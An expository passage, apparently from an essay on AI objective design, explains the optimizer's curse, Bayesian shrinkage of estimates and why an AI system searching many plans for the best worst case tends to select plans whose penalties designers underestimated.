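All the sizing methods become less reliable as a system considers more options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate are likely to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are each worth 0 and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

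The disappointment grows with the number of options, as the highest estimate averages 1.54 with ten options, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. If the designers want the set to cancel this bias, its safeguard has to grow with the number of options. A safeguard that was right for ten options would be less than half as large as needed for 1,000. These figures assume that all the options are equally good. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, and this still holds after Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* replaced some of the paper's simulated figures.

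Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An option with an estimated value of 3 and an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6. An option with an estimated value of 2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 and becomes the better choice. This method requires knowing how widely the true values vary and how large the errors are, and for an AI system's objective both figures would be guesses.

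*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) finds that even decisions that protect against a set of distributions tend to cost more than expected on new data, although they do better than ordinary stochastic programming. In a stocking problem, letting the set change with the decision substantially reduced this excess cost but took more computing time.

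The λ example has a set of this kind, because the bold plan loses 15 points per unit of λ and the careful plan loses only 4. Designers could make the penalty grow with the distance from familiar actions, where their estimates are least reliable. But they also have to estimate the penalties. If they believed the bold plan lost only 5 points per unit, the system would choose it for every λ below 2. At λ = 1, they would expect a worst case of 5, but the true worst case would be −5.

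A system that searches thousands of plans for the best worst case tends to pick plans whose penalties the designers have underestimated. Raising λ to enlarge the set doesn't correct this, because it scales every penalty and its error by the same factor. Designers can limit the damage by giving the system a short list of plans and having people check the penalty for each one.
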